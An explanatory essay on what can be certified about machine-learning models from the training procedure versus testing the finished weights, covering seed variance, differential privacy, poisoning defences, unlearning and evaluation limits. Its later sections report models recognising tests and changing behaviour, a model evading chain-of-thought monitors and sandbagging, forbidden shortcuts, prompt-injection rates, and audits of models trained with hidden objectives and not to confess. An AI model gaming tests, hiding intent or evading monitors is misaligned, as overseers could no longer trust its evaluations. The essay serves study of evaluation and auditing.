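*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) provides the most thorough evidence that the seed makes little difference. Jordan trained a small ResNet 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the seed. Accuracy on the 10,000 test images averaged 94.42 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best run scored 1.4 points higher than the worst.

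Jordan suspected that the lucky runs were not really better. He split the test images into two halves and selected the quarter of the runs that did best on the first half. On the second half, those runs beat the average by only 0.02 points, so choosing a seed by its test score would have been almost useless.

His explanation is that the networks make nearly independent errors. Each test image i has its own error rate εᵢ, the share of runs that get it wrong. If every run flipped a separate biased coin for each of the n images, the variance of the test accuracy between runs would be

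(1/n²) × sum of εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

For these networks, the formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149. Only the small excess can come from real differences in quality. Subtracting the variances gives a standard deviation for those differences of √(0.149² − 0.145²), or about 0.034 points. Jordan's exact estimate is 0.033.

The same calculation explains how average accuracy can stay steady while answers on individual photographs vary from network to network. About 36 percent of Jordan's networks labelled one particular test photograph correctly. A buyer who cared about that photograph would learn very little from the average accuracy of 94.42 percent, however reliably the training procedure reproduced it.

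Small language models, at least, seem to follow the same pattern. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Every run used the same 300-billion-token collection, but the seed changed the starting weights and the make-up of the batches. At each size, average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent across seeds.

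The individual answers agreed much less. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 if two models always give the same answer and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. Kappa settled at about 0.5 on two science tests. Two of the 50 runs, both at the largest size, ended with clearly worse accuracy. Their loss had jumped suddenly during training, so a developer who kept the training logs would have had a warning. But nobody could have identified those two seeds before training from the code, data and settings alone.

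### Equal scores and unequal behaviour

Jordan's result applies to test images of the same kind as the training images. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied how models perform on other kinds of data. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on ordinary test data. Nothing in the procedure then favours the models that also do well on other data, so which model the developer gets depends partly on chance.

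They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with 50 different seeds, and fine-tuned a larger network, BiT, 30 times. They then ran stress tests, which use inputs designed to probe for a particular weakness. Some used damaged copies of the ordinary test images, and another used ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

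| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 runs' scores varied about 24 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A run's score on ordinary images barely helped predict its score on the damaged images. The size of the effect depends on the test, and on ObjectNet the runs' scores varied only slightly more than on ordinary images.

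Jordan found the same exception in his data. Across 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, true accuracy varied by 0.034 points on the ordinary images and by 0.257 points on a set of sketches of the same objects. His findings therefore agree with those of D'Amour and colleagues more than the papers' titles suggest.

Some of the stress tests measured behaviour that an assessor might well want to certify. D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT, a language model from Google, from scratch five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 models did about equally well, and their scores correlated with human judgements at 0.87 to 0.90. The researchers then checked whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for many other professions. The correlation between a model's gender associations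 and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models. Some models thus relied on gender much more than others, although the training procedure was the same.

Their medical examples are less certain. Ten networks for detecting eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Ten networks for skin conditions also seemed to vary more for some skin types than overall, but for one of those types the difference could easily have been sampling noise. Van der Wal and colleagues saw large variation on tests of gender bias and suspected that the tests were unreliable. A small or badly designed stress test can exaggerate how much the results of identical training procedures vary.

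Seeds can also decide whether a model acquires an ability at all. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) shows this most clearly with English grammar. To turn a statement into a question, a speaker moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, so "the unicorn that can sing does move" becomes "does the unicorn that can sing move?" A network could instead learn to move whichever auxiliary comes first, which gives "can the unicorn that sing does move?" Every training question fit both rules. The researchers trained 80 networks with different seeds and tested them on sentences for which the rules give different results. Most six-layer networks scored 100 percent, but some scored 0 percent because they had learned to move the first auxiliary.

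They found similar splits in other tasks. In one, they trained 200 networks at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs formed two clusters, one that could mostly do the longer sums and one that mostly could not. The share of runs that succeeded generally rose with network size.

Training a large language model from scratch many times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues simulated it. They took Qwen2.5, an open language model with half a billion weights, replaced part of its final layers with random numbers in 80 different ways, and trained each version further. One tenth of the new training data consisted of multiple-choice questions. Some versions then scored near 0 percent on such questions because they had not learned the answer format, while others scored at least 25 percent, the result expected from guessing.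 The training loss did not split into two groups in this way. When the model had 1.5 billion weights and the data stayed the same, every version learned the format. Larger models may therefore vary less in whether they learn a given ability, though they could still vary on a harder one.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Most developers start from a model that somebody has already trained, which should make their runs more alike. Kwok and colleagues found such networks far less sensitive to small changes than freshly initialised ones. But on two of the five language tasks they tried with BERT, the copies given the longest initial training were more sensitive than those given less.

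Jordan's results for BERT also depended on the model's size. He fine-tuned two sizes 1,000 times each on the same task, and true accuracy varied by about 0.21 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger. Repeated fine-tuning therefore does not always reproduce even average performance.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three fine-tuning runs of a model with 35 billion weights that differed only in the seed. Their accuracies spanned 7.7 points, more than the effect of any change to the data or the recipe in the same study. Yet the seed hardly affected the habits that training had directly taught. All three models always wrote out their reasoning in Greek, as intended, and at about the same length. Three runs of one configuration can't establish how common this pattern is.

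Reinforcement learning used to be notorious for results that depended on the random seed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2018 experiment by Henderson and colleagues with five algorithms and six simulated control tasks, in which changing only the seed could produce learning curves that did not overlap. Recent results for language models vary less. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), three nearly identical runs of an eight-billion-weight model ended within 1.6 points of one another on one set of tasks and within 2.0 points on another, although one run used a different learning rate. All three started from the same trained model, which may partly explain why their scores were so close.

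Averages can again hide larger differences. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports reinforcement learning on programming problems with three seeds per setting. For a model with 32 billion weights, the share of problems solved had a standard deviation of at most half a point, but the rates of particular kinds of failure varied by one to three points. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that language models trained with the same recipe can be vulnerable to different jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

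### What a certificate for a procedure would cover

Suppose an assessor certifies a company's training procedure, and the company may then sell any model the procedure produces. This could work reasonably well for average accuracy on familiar kinds of input. A few runs would show how much the average varies, and a quick test of each new model would catch a failed run like the two in PolyPythias.

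Rare or untested behaviour is much harder to cover this way. A few clean results can't rule out an uncommon fault. If an assessor trains ten models with different seeds and all of them pass a stress test, they can be 95 percent confident only that fewer than about 26 percent of runs would fail. To lower that limit to 1 percent, the assessor would need 299 models with no failures. Zhao and colleagues could train hundreds of tiny networks, but nobody will train a leading language model 299 times to certify its recipe. Testing the model the company intends to sell requires no extra training runs, and the result applies to the weights customers will use.

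The certificate could instead name the seed and require the company to switch off hardware variation. The procedure would then produce one set of weights, and every test of those weights would apply to any exact copy. But this would in effect certify the model, because the assessor would still have learned about its behaviour by testing it.

Naming the seed also doesn't show how the company chose it. A careful developer might train several models with different seeds and keep the one that does best on stress tests. In Zhao and colleagues' grammar task, this would have been a good way to get a network that had learned the right rule. A dishonest developer could use the same method to find a model that passes the assessor's known tests but has a weakness elsewhere. Recording which of a thousand seeds the developer picked takes only 10 bits, so someone reviewing the code could easily overlook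 the choice.

A certificate for one set of weights avoids this uncertainty about other runs, but it no longer applies once the company trains again. Even with the same code, data and seed, a new graphics processor or library version can change the order of some additions. Summers and Dinneen's one-bit experiment suggests that this could make the new model disagree with the old one about as often as if it had started from entirely different weights. The new model would probably get the same average score, but the company would have to repeat the stress tests.

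## What can be proved from the training procedure alone

Some training algorithms guarantee certain properties whatever data they train on, so a company doesn't have to repeat its tests for those properties after every training run. A few of these properties can't be confirmed by looking at the weights, and they are the strongest reason to check the procedure.

### Limiting what one record can change

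Differential privacy is a proved limit on how much any one training record can change the distribution of a training algorithm's outputs. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains an extra record. Training is partly random, so each dataset gives every possible set of weights some probability. The algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every collection S of possible results,

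P(training on D gives a result in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a result in S) + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ mean more privacy. D and D′ can swap places, so the limit works in both directions.

S can be any collection of weight settings, such as all those that make a model complete a certain sentence with a stranger's phone number. Suppose ε is 2 and δ is small enough to ignore. If training without the page that contains the number would produce such a model in one run in a million, then training with the page would produce one in at most about 7.4 runs in a million, because e² is about 7.4.

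Ordinary gradient descent gives no such guarantee, since one unusual example can have a very large gradient. The usual private version changes the step:

1. Put each example into the batch with a small fixed probability.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each example in the batch.
3. If a gradient, treated as a vector, is longer than a limit C, shrink it to length C.
4. Add the gradients together, then add random noise to every entry, with a standard deviation proportional to C.
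5. Divide by the batch size and move the weights as usual.

Shrinking the gradients limits how much one example can change their sum, and the noise hides a change of that size. The proof adds up the small privacy loss from each step. It holds whatever the examples contain and however many local minima the loss function has, so it applies to networks whose final weights nobody could predict.

Nobody can establish this property by inspecting one set of weights. A program that ignores its data and always outputs the same weight file is perfectly private. Another program outputs that same file if Alice's medical record is in the data and a different file if it isn't, so its output reveals whether her record was there. An inspector who has only the file can't tell which program produced it. Tests on the file can expose a failure, for example if the model reproduces a record that appeared only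 once, but they can't show that the probabilities of the other possible files were right.

The guarantee also depends on the noise staying secret. If the company publishes the seed, training becomes a fixed calculation, and someone who knows the rest of the data can run it with and without Alice's record and see which result matches the company's model. A public certificate that includes the seed so that others can reproduce the model exactly would end the privacy guarantee.

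### VaultGemma

Google used this method to train VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the largest open-weight language model yet trained with differential privacy from the start. Its privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

Training took 100,000 steps, with an average batch of 517,989 sequences. The batches had to be this large because of the noise. In each weight, its standard deviation was about 0.61 times C, the limit on what one sequence could contribute. Across all billion weights, the noise forms a vector about 19,000 times as long as C, so only the combined signal from a very large batch stands out against it. Choosing the batches at random also helps to protect privacy. The dataset held 13 trillion tokens, so a given sequence would take part in about four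 steps on average, and an attacker wouldn't know which ones.

Sinha and colleagues also tested the finished model by giving it 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages and checking whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no copying, even when they counted continuations that differed by up to 10 percent. All the Gemma models that Google had trained without differential privacy reproduced some passages.

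Privacy made the model much less capable. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, VaultGemma scored 11.2 percent, compared with 39.8 percent for the similar-sized Gemma 3 1B and 6.0 percent for GPT-2. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 39.1 percent, lower than both. Sinha and colleagues judged it comparable to ordinary models from about five years earlier. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured what share of the models' written statements were correct. On science topics, VaultGemma averaged 39.5 percent, Gemma 3 1B 50.4 and GPT-2 39.1. Some of the gap may have other causes, because VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 data and training recipe.

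### How the guarantee weakens for several records

A person's details often appear in more than one place. To find the limit for k sequences, remove them one at a time and apply the definition each time. Write P(D) for the probability that training on D gives a result in S, D₁ for the data without one of the sequences, and D₂ for the data without two. Then

P(D) ≤ e^ε × P(D₁) + δ ≤ e^ε × (e^ε × P(D₂) + δ) + δ = e^(2ε) × P(D₂) + (1 + e^ε) × δ

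After k removals, the factor is e^(kε) and the added term is δ × (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1). The last column of this table applies VaultGemma's values to a result that would have a one-in-a-billion chance without the sequences.

| Sequences, k | Factor, e^(2k) | Added term | Highest possible chance with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 in 133 million |
| 3 | 403 | 6.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 in 2.4 million |
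| 5 | 22,026 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 45,000 |
| 7 | 1.2 million | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 820 |
| 10 | 485 million | 0.008 | 1 in 2 |

At ten sequences, the limit is above 100 percent for any result that had more than about a two-in-a-billion chance to begin with, so the guarantee has no practical use.

VaultGemma's training data contained this kind of repetition. A document could enter the data up to seven times, although for most sources it entered fewer than three times, and Sinha and colleagues counted repeated sequences separately. A long document also fills several sequences. The table gives the worst case that the definition allows. A direct analysis of the noise might give a better limit for ten sequences, but the reported guarantee covers only one sequence. That guarantee offers no useful protection against someone who plants 250 documents, the number that was enough in the poisoning experiments,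 because the factor would be e^500.

### Votes that a few planted examples can't overturn

A different training method can limit the effect of planted examples directly. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, divide the training data among many networks and let them vote:

1. A fixed formula turns each training image into a number, such as the sum of its pixel values, and the number assigns the image to one of k groups.
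2. A separate network trains on each group, with a fixed order and a fixed seed.
3. All k networks label a new image, and the label with the most votes wins.

An image's group depends only on the image itself. Adding or removing one therefore changes one group, one network and at most one vote. (Altering an image counts as two changes, because it removes the old version and adds a new one.) Suppose 30 of 50 networks vote for "cat" and 12 for "dog". Nine changes could at most turn nine votes from "cat" to "dog" and produce a tie at 21, so eight changes can't alter the result. In general, the number of changes that can't alter the winning label is

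(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2, rounded down

with one vote less for the winner if the rule for ties favours the runner-up. This number is the image's certificate. The proof holds for any planted images, including kinds of attack that nobody has thought of. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), it also covers hidden triggers, as long as the trigger has no effect on networks with clean training data.

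The protection lowers accuracy because each network is trained on so little data. In this table, at least half of the test images got the right label and had a certificate at least as large as the value in the last column.

| Dataset | Networks | Accuracy | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
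| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |

A single modern network trained on all of CIFAR-10 gets well over 90 percent accuracy. Levine and Feizi did much better against attackers who can change only the labels, because all the networks can then safely learn from the full set of unlabelled images. On CIFAR-10, the method withstood 392 changed labels at 89.0 percent accuracy.

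Later work improved the certificates. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), for example, uses each example in several networks. There may not be much more to gain, because if the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, voting among networks that learn from as few examples as possible is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

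The method would be very demanding for a language model. To withstand 250 planted documents, the winning answer needs a lead of about 500 votes, so the method would need at least 500 networks even if they all agreed. With 500 networks, each would get only 11 billion of Olmo 3's 5.5 trillion training tokens, and every answer would require running all of them.

A certificate also doesn't mean that the label is right, because all the networks can agree on a wrong one. The theorem follows from the procedure, but the size of an image's certificate depends on the number of votes, and finding that requires running the trained networks on the image.

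### Showing that a record was not used

European data protection law gives people a right to have their data erased. A company that has trained a model on someone's record may therefore want to prove that the model no longer depends on it. The straightforward method is to retrain without the record. Methods that use less computation adjust the existing weights to try to get close to the model that retraining would give. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that nobody can verify the removal by inspecting the weights, because different datasets can produce the same weights.

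A model with a single weight, w, that outputs w for every input shows that different training data can produce the same weights at every step. With squared error, the slope for a target y is 2(w − y), so the average slope over a batch depends only on w and the average target. A batch with targets 0.2 and 0.6 therefore changes w by the same amount as a batch with 0.3 and 0.5. If someone asks the company to prove that it never used the 0.2, it can present a false history that has 0.3 and 0.5 instead and still gives the correct value of w at every step.

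In a real network, a false batch has to match millions of slopes at once. The match needn't be exact, though, because a verifier who recomputes the steps has to tolerate small rounding differences. Thudi and colleagues prove that matching gets easier as batches grow, because large batches from the same source have nearly equal average gradients. They also tested this on a small network trained on MNIST digits. For steps that had used a certain image, they searched random batches without that image and kept the one that gave the most similar step. With large batches, the resulting weights were a distance of only about 10⁻⁶ from the real ones.

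They conclude that an auditor can check only one claim about removal, which is that the company ran a particular algorithm, and they compare this with differential privacy. The company would still need outside scrutiny to show that it ran the algorithm.

False histories may be easier to catch than this suggests. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured how much honest recomputations differ. At 32-bit precision on the same graphics processor, the differences were at most about 10⁻⁶ and often much smaller. False steps that replaced a whole batch produced errors at least 10,000 times the largest honest difference. Replacing one image in a large batch sometimes came much closer to the honest result, especially at lower precision, but the results varied during training, and a forger has to replace the image every time it occurs.

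The verifier still has to know how much difference to allow. A verifier who sets the limit at 10⁻⁸ after testing one type of graphics processor could reject a genuine history that differs by 10⁻⁶ because it was produced on another type. If the original hardware and software are available, the verifier can eliminate the variation and allow no difference. Suliman and colleagues cite a proof by Baluta and colleagues that the existing forging methods can't pass that test.

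Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) prove in *The Measure of Deception* that very few possible data points have nearly the same gradient as a given one. The proof covers simple models and, under some assumptions, more complex ones. A forger would therefore probably need strange-looking data, which a statistical test could pick out.

These replies are about checking the history of a training run, and they provide no way to tell from the final weights that a record was absent from training. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) does not use the comparison with retraining, which it describes as generally impossible to audit. It proposes a statistical test of whether the model's outputs still depend on the erased information.

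Which approach is better depends on what the person wants to know. Whether the company used a record is a fact about the past, so evidence about the training procedure is the right evidence for it. But if two histories lead to exactly the same weights, the model will behave the same way and reveal the same phone numbers whichever one is true, so an assessor worried about what it will reveal learns nothing more from knowing which history is true.

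### A limit on average error

A model that fits many examples and has a short enough description will do nearly as well on new examples of the same kind. This theorem is the best mathematical support for the idea that simplicity brings assurance. In the version that Qiu and colleagues give, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R ≤ R̂ + Δ × √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

R is the model's average loss on new examples, and R̂ is its average loss on the n training examples. The loss for one example lies between 0 and Δ, and L is the length of the model's description in bits. (This δ has nothing to do with the one in differential privacy.)

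For a model chosen before any examples are seen, the chance that its average loss on n random examples is more than t below its true average is at most e^(−2nt²/Δ²). But training uses the examples to choose a model, so the limit has to hold for every model that might have been chosen. The proof therefore divides the total permitted chance of failure, δ, among all possible descriptions, giving each L-bit description δ/2^L. These shares add up to at most δ if no description is the beginning of another. Setting e^(−2nt²/Δ²) equal to δ/2^L and solving for t gives the second term of the formula.

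Suppose an image classifier gets 2 percent of 50,000 training photographs wrong and has a description of 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits. The loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, so Δ is 1. With δ = 0.01, the second term is

√((8,000 × 0.693 + 4.6) / 100,000) ≈ 0.236

The error rate on new photographs is therefore at most 25.6 percent, with 99 percent confidence. If the description were the CIFAR-10 network's 53 MB weight file, the second term would be about 54, and the formula would not limit the error rate, which can't exceed 1 anyway.

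The description also can't take the training data as given. Otherwise, it could be this program:

```
if the photograph is in the training set:
    output its recorded label
otherwise:
    output "cat"
```

For someone who already has the training set, the program is perhaps 1,000 bits long. It makes no errors on the training photographs, so the formula would limit its error rate on new ones to about 8 percent. With ten equally common categories, its actual error rate on new photographs is about 90 percent. The proof fails because the list of descriptions must be fixed before anyone draws the examples, and this program's behavior depends on which examples they draw.

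A short training program has the same defect, since it describes the weights only to someone who already has the data. This theorem therefore gives no guarantee for a model on the basis of a short training program. The theorem can be used with the requential code, because the receiver never gets any real data.

Successive tokens in a text aren't independent, so Qiu and colleagues use another version of the formula for language models, which applies to slightly smoothed predictions:

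R ≤ R̂ + C ln V + (Σ + √2) × √C

Here V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, Σ measures how much the loss varies, and C is roughly L ln 2 divided by the number of training tokens. At 1 bit per weight and 20 training tokens per weight, C is about 0.035. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the largest gap the formula allows between the loss on new text and the loss on the training text is at least 0.64. With a gap of 0.64, the right token typically gets about half the probability in new text that it gets in the training text.

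This limit is loose, but Qiu and colleagues report that it is the best so far for language models with a billion weights. It gets tighter as models grow, because larger models need fewer bits per weight. When the researchers trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the limit was lowest after about one pass and then rose, which fits the usual finding that models start to memorise repeated text. Like the code lengths, these guarantees apply only to the distilled student.

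Testing the finished model gives a much tighter limit on average error. The model is fixed before anyone draws the test examples, so the limit does not depend on description length. With 10,000 new photographs and the same 99 percent confidence, the second term is √(4.6 / 20,000), or about 1.5 percentage points instead of 23.6.

Both limits apply to average loss on examples from the same source as the training or test data. A fault that appears on one input in a million raises the average error rate by at most 0.0001 percentage points, so a model can have the fault and still satisfy either limit. An attacker who knows about the fault can use that input every time. The limits also don't apply to new conditions, such as the pixelated images that the ResNet-50 networks handled badly.

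### Why these proofs don't settle particular behaviour

These proofs put upper bounds on how much a training record can influence the model, how much the model can leak about that record, or how large the average error can be. None of them shows that a large model will refuse to help with a burglary or never write insecure code.

A guarantee that holds for every dataset must also hold for one in which every example shows the unwanted behaviour, and a network flexible enough to learn from those examples will learn that behaviour. If Google had trained VaultGemma on nothing but insecure code, the privacy guarantee would still hold, but the model would write insecure code. A proof about a particular behaviour therefore has to restrict what the network can do or use facts about its data.

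Restrictions can be easy to prove. A classifier with ten outputs can't give an eleventh answer, and the rule against early passing worked whatever KataGo's weights were. The proof for the four-weight network used facts about its thousand pictures. A similar proof for a language model would have to use facts about trillions of tokens of text and follow the tokens' effects through every step of training.

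## What can be learned by examining the finished model

Anyone who has a finished large language model can ask it for help with a burglary and read the answer, though nobody can prove from the training procedure that it will refuse. Customers run the finished weights, which already reflect any effects of mislabelled photographs, unlucky random seeds, rounding differences and library bugs. A tester therefore doesn't need to know about any of these, or have a theory of how a fault arose. Wang and colleagues found KataGo's ring weakness by playing against the trained network, and the cause of the weakness is still uncertain.

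An assessor can establish a few properties, such as differential privacy, only from the training procedure. For everything else, the assessor can run the model on test inputs, study the numbers it computes internally, or try to prove mathematically what it will output.

### What a clean set of tests establishes

The limit for randomly sampled documents, about 3/m after m clean ones, also applies to test inputs, and it is easy to derive. If a model fails on a share p of the inputs it will meet in use, the chance of seeing no failures in n random inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent and solving for a small p gives the limit at 95 percent confidence:

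p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

After 30,000 conversations without a failure, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the model fails in fewer than about one conversation in 10,000. If the model has ten million conversations a day, that limit still allows up to 1,000 failures a day. Lowering the limit to one in a billion would take about three billion conversations without a failure. One failure among the 30,000 would raise the limit to about 4.7 in 30,000, or one in 6,300.

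The formula requires the test inputs to be a random sample of the inputs the model will receive, and someone has to notice every failure. Attackers break the first requirement because they choose their inputs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for its flagship model, reports that the model resisted 99.79 percent of indirect prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material such as a web page the model reads. As an illustration, if every attempt had an independent 0.21 percent chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 330 attempts, though real attempts aren't independent. For another kind of attack, OpenAI uses a stricter measure: the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts.

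A hidden trigger phrase is even harder to detect by testing. If the phrase never occurs in the test inputs, a million tests without a failure provide no information about how the model responds to it. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

### Models that recognise tests

Language models can often tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked questions such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally. They measured the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model scored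 highest in each of the three commercial families. The models were probably reacting partly to style, since which model had written a real-use transcript explained about 11 percent of the variation in scores.

The benchmark measures whether models can recognise a test when asked, which doesn't establish that they do so unprompted. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite other evidence on that. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems, found that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of its runs on scheming tests. Anthropic reported that a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, mentioned being tested 20 percent of the time early in training and 80 percent by the end.

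Recognising a test can make a model behave worse as well as better. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study that the OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published in November 2026. They tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with the same models' behaviour in similar situations in anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The models mentioned being evaluated in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test runs and 4.6 to 23.5 percent of real cases. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

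The likely explanation is that many models misjudged what the test was for. Models succeeded 61.3 percent of the time when they correctly guessed that they were supposed to respect the warnings, but only 22.8 percent of the time when they guessed that the warnings were malicious instructions to resist. Hsu and Arnesen could match test cases to real ones only approximately, and six models are a small sample.

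There is also some evidence of the opposite effect. The forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an environment that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent after peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it. peralice calls these results very tentative because they come from a couple of days' work.

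To correct a test result for this effect, an assessor would need to know how much recognising the test changed the model's behaviour, and in which direction. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 barely estimates either. The card does report how often the problem arises. In 43 percent of the transcripts from an automated audit, a judge model concluded from readings of Mythos 5.2's internal state that Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models.

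Recognising a test may have little effect on a model's behaviour in many cases. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues found reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. But the paper also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give an opinion on a model's alignment because the model seemed to have recognised the evaluation. More realistic tests help only for a time, since OpenAI says an environment that seems real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

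### What researchers can read inside a model

A model's activations may show that it has recognised a test even if it doesn't say so. A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations, with weights trained to answer one yes-or-no question. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes to separate test prompts from real ones in six models. In every model, a probe on the best layer had an AUROC above 0.7, so the activations contained information about which prompts were tests.

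Researchers can sometimes use what they learn by examining a model to fix a test. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. By adjusting the model's activations, they got it to behave during tests as it did with real users. An assessor who can only send the model questions can't do this, because it requires access to the activations.

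A probe detects only what researchers trained it to detect. The Jacobian lens, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in July 2026, is more open-ended. A Jacobian is a table of slopes, each giving the rate at which one output changes with one internal number. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) uses these slopes to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (Bownds, 2026) explains that the method measures an activation's effect on later outputs and averages it over many contexts. A researcher can then see that "France" is active in the model before the word appears in its answer. The model can use this one representation to recall the country's capital, currency or continent.

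The concepts the lens can read make up what Gurnee and colleagues call the J-space. *A global emergent workspace in language models (J-space)*, a repost of Anthropic's summary, says that most of what a language model does, including speaking fluently, using correct grammar and recalling simple facts, does not involve the J-space. When the researchers stopped Claude from using its J-space, it still conversed normally but lost its more complex reasoning abilities.

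This is hard to turn into a percentage of the model that remains unexplained. The J-space patterns are smaller in magnitude than the model's other representations but have a large effect on reasoning, so the share of activity a method captures can be very different from the share of behaviour it explains. What falls outside the J-space also matters for security. For example, the lens might well miss a model completing a sentence with a stranger's phone number, because this seems closer to recalling a simple fact than to deliberate reasoning. The lens is more promising for finding a plan that the model is working through.

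Reasoning models also write out a chain of thought before answering. Anyone with access to it can read it, which is much easier than interpreting activations, but the chain of thought may be becoming a less reliable source of evidence. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. When researchers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors noticing. OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods that don't depend on the chain of thought.

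### Searching for a hidden behaviour

Researchers can compare these methods by hiding something in a model and testing which methods help someone find it. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) credits Marks and colleagues with introducing such audits in 2025. They trained a language model with a flawed reward system so that it acquired a hidden objective, then judged auditing techniques by how much they helped diagnose that objective.

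*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to 56 models, all based on Llama 3.3, an open language model with 70 billion weights. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a certain country. Half had learned their behaviour from example conversations, and half from invented documents that described it. Further training taught all of them not to confess.

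The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each audit, which counted as a success if any of them was right. The researchers ran 16 audits for every combination of target model and tool.

| Extra tool | Requires the weights | Successful audits |
|---|---|---|
| None | no | 35.5% |
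| Many varied texts for the target to continue, without chat formatting | no | 58.0% |
| Many varied prompts for the target to write the user's next message | no | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings that the target's answer must begin with | no | 51.6% |
| Adjusting activations to make answers more honest | yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't require the weights, but they require more control over the model's input than many companies give their customers. Tools that read or adjusted activations raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent for models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. These tools made almost no difference for models that had learned from conversations.

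Having the weights may still be useful. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the auditor sometimes failed even when a tool had given it good evidence, because it used the tool too little or couldn't turn the evidence into a guess. A more capable auditor might do better with the same tools. None of the tools let the auditor read the training data, so we can't tell from these results how much that would have helped.

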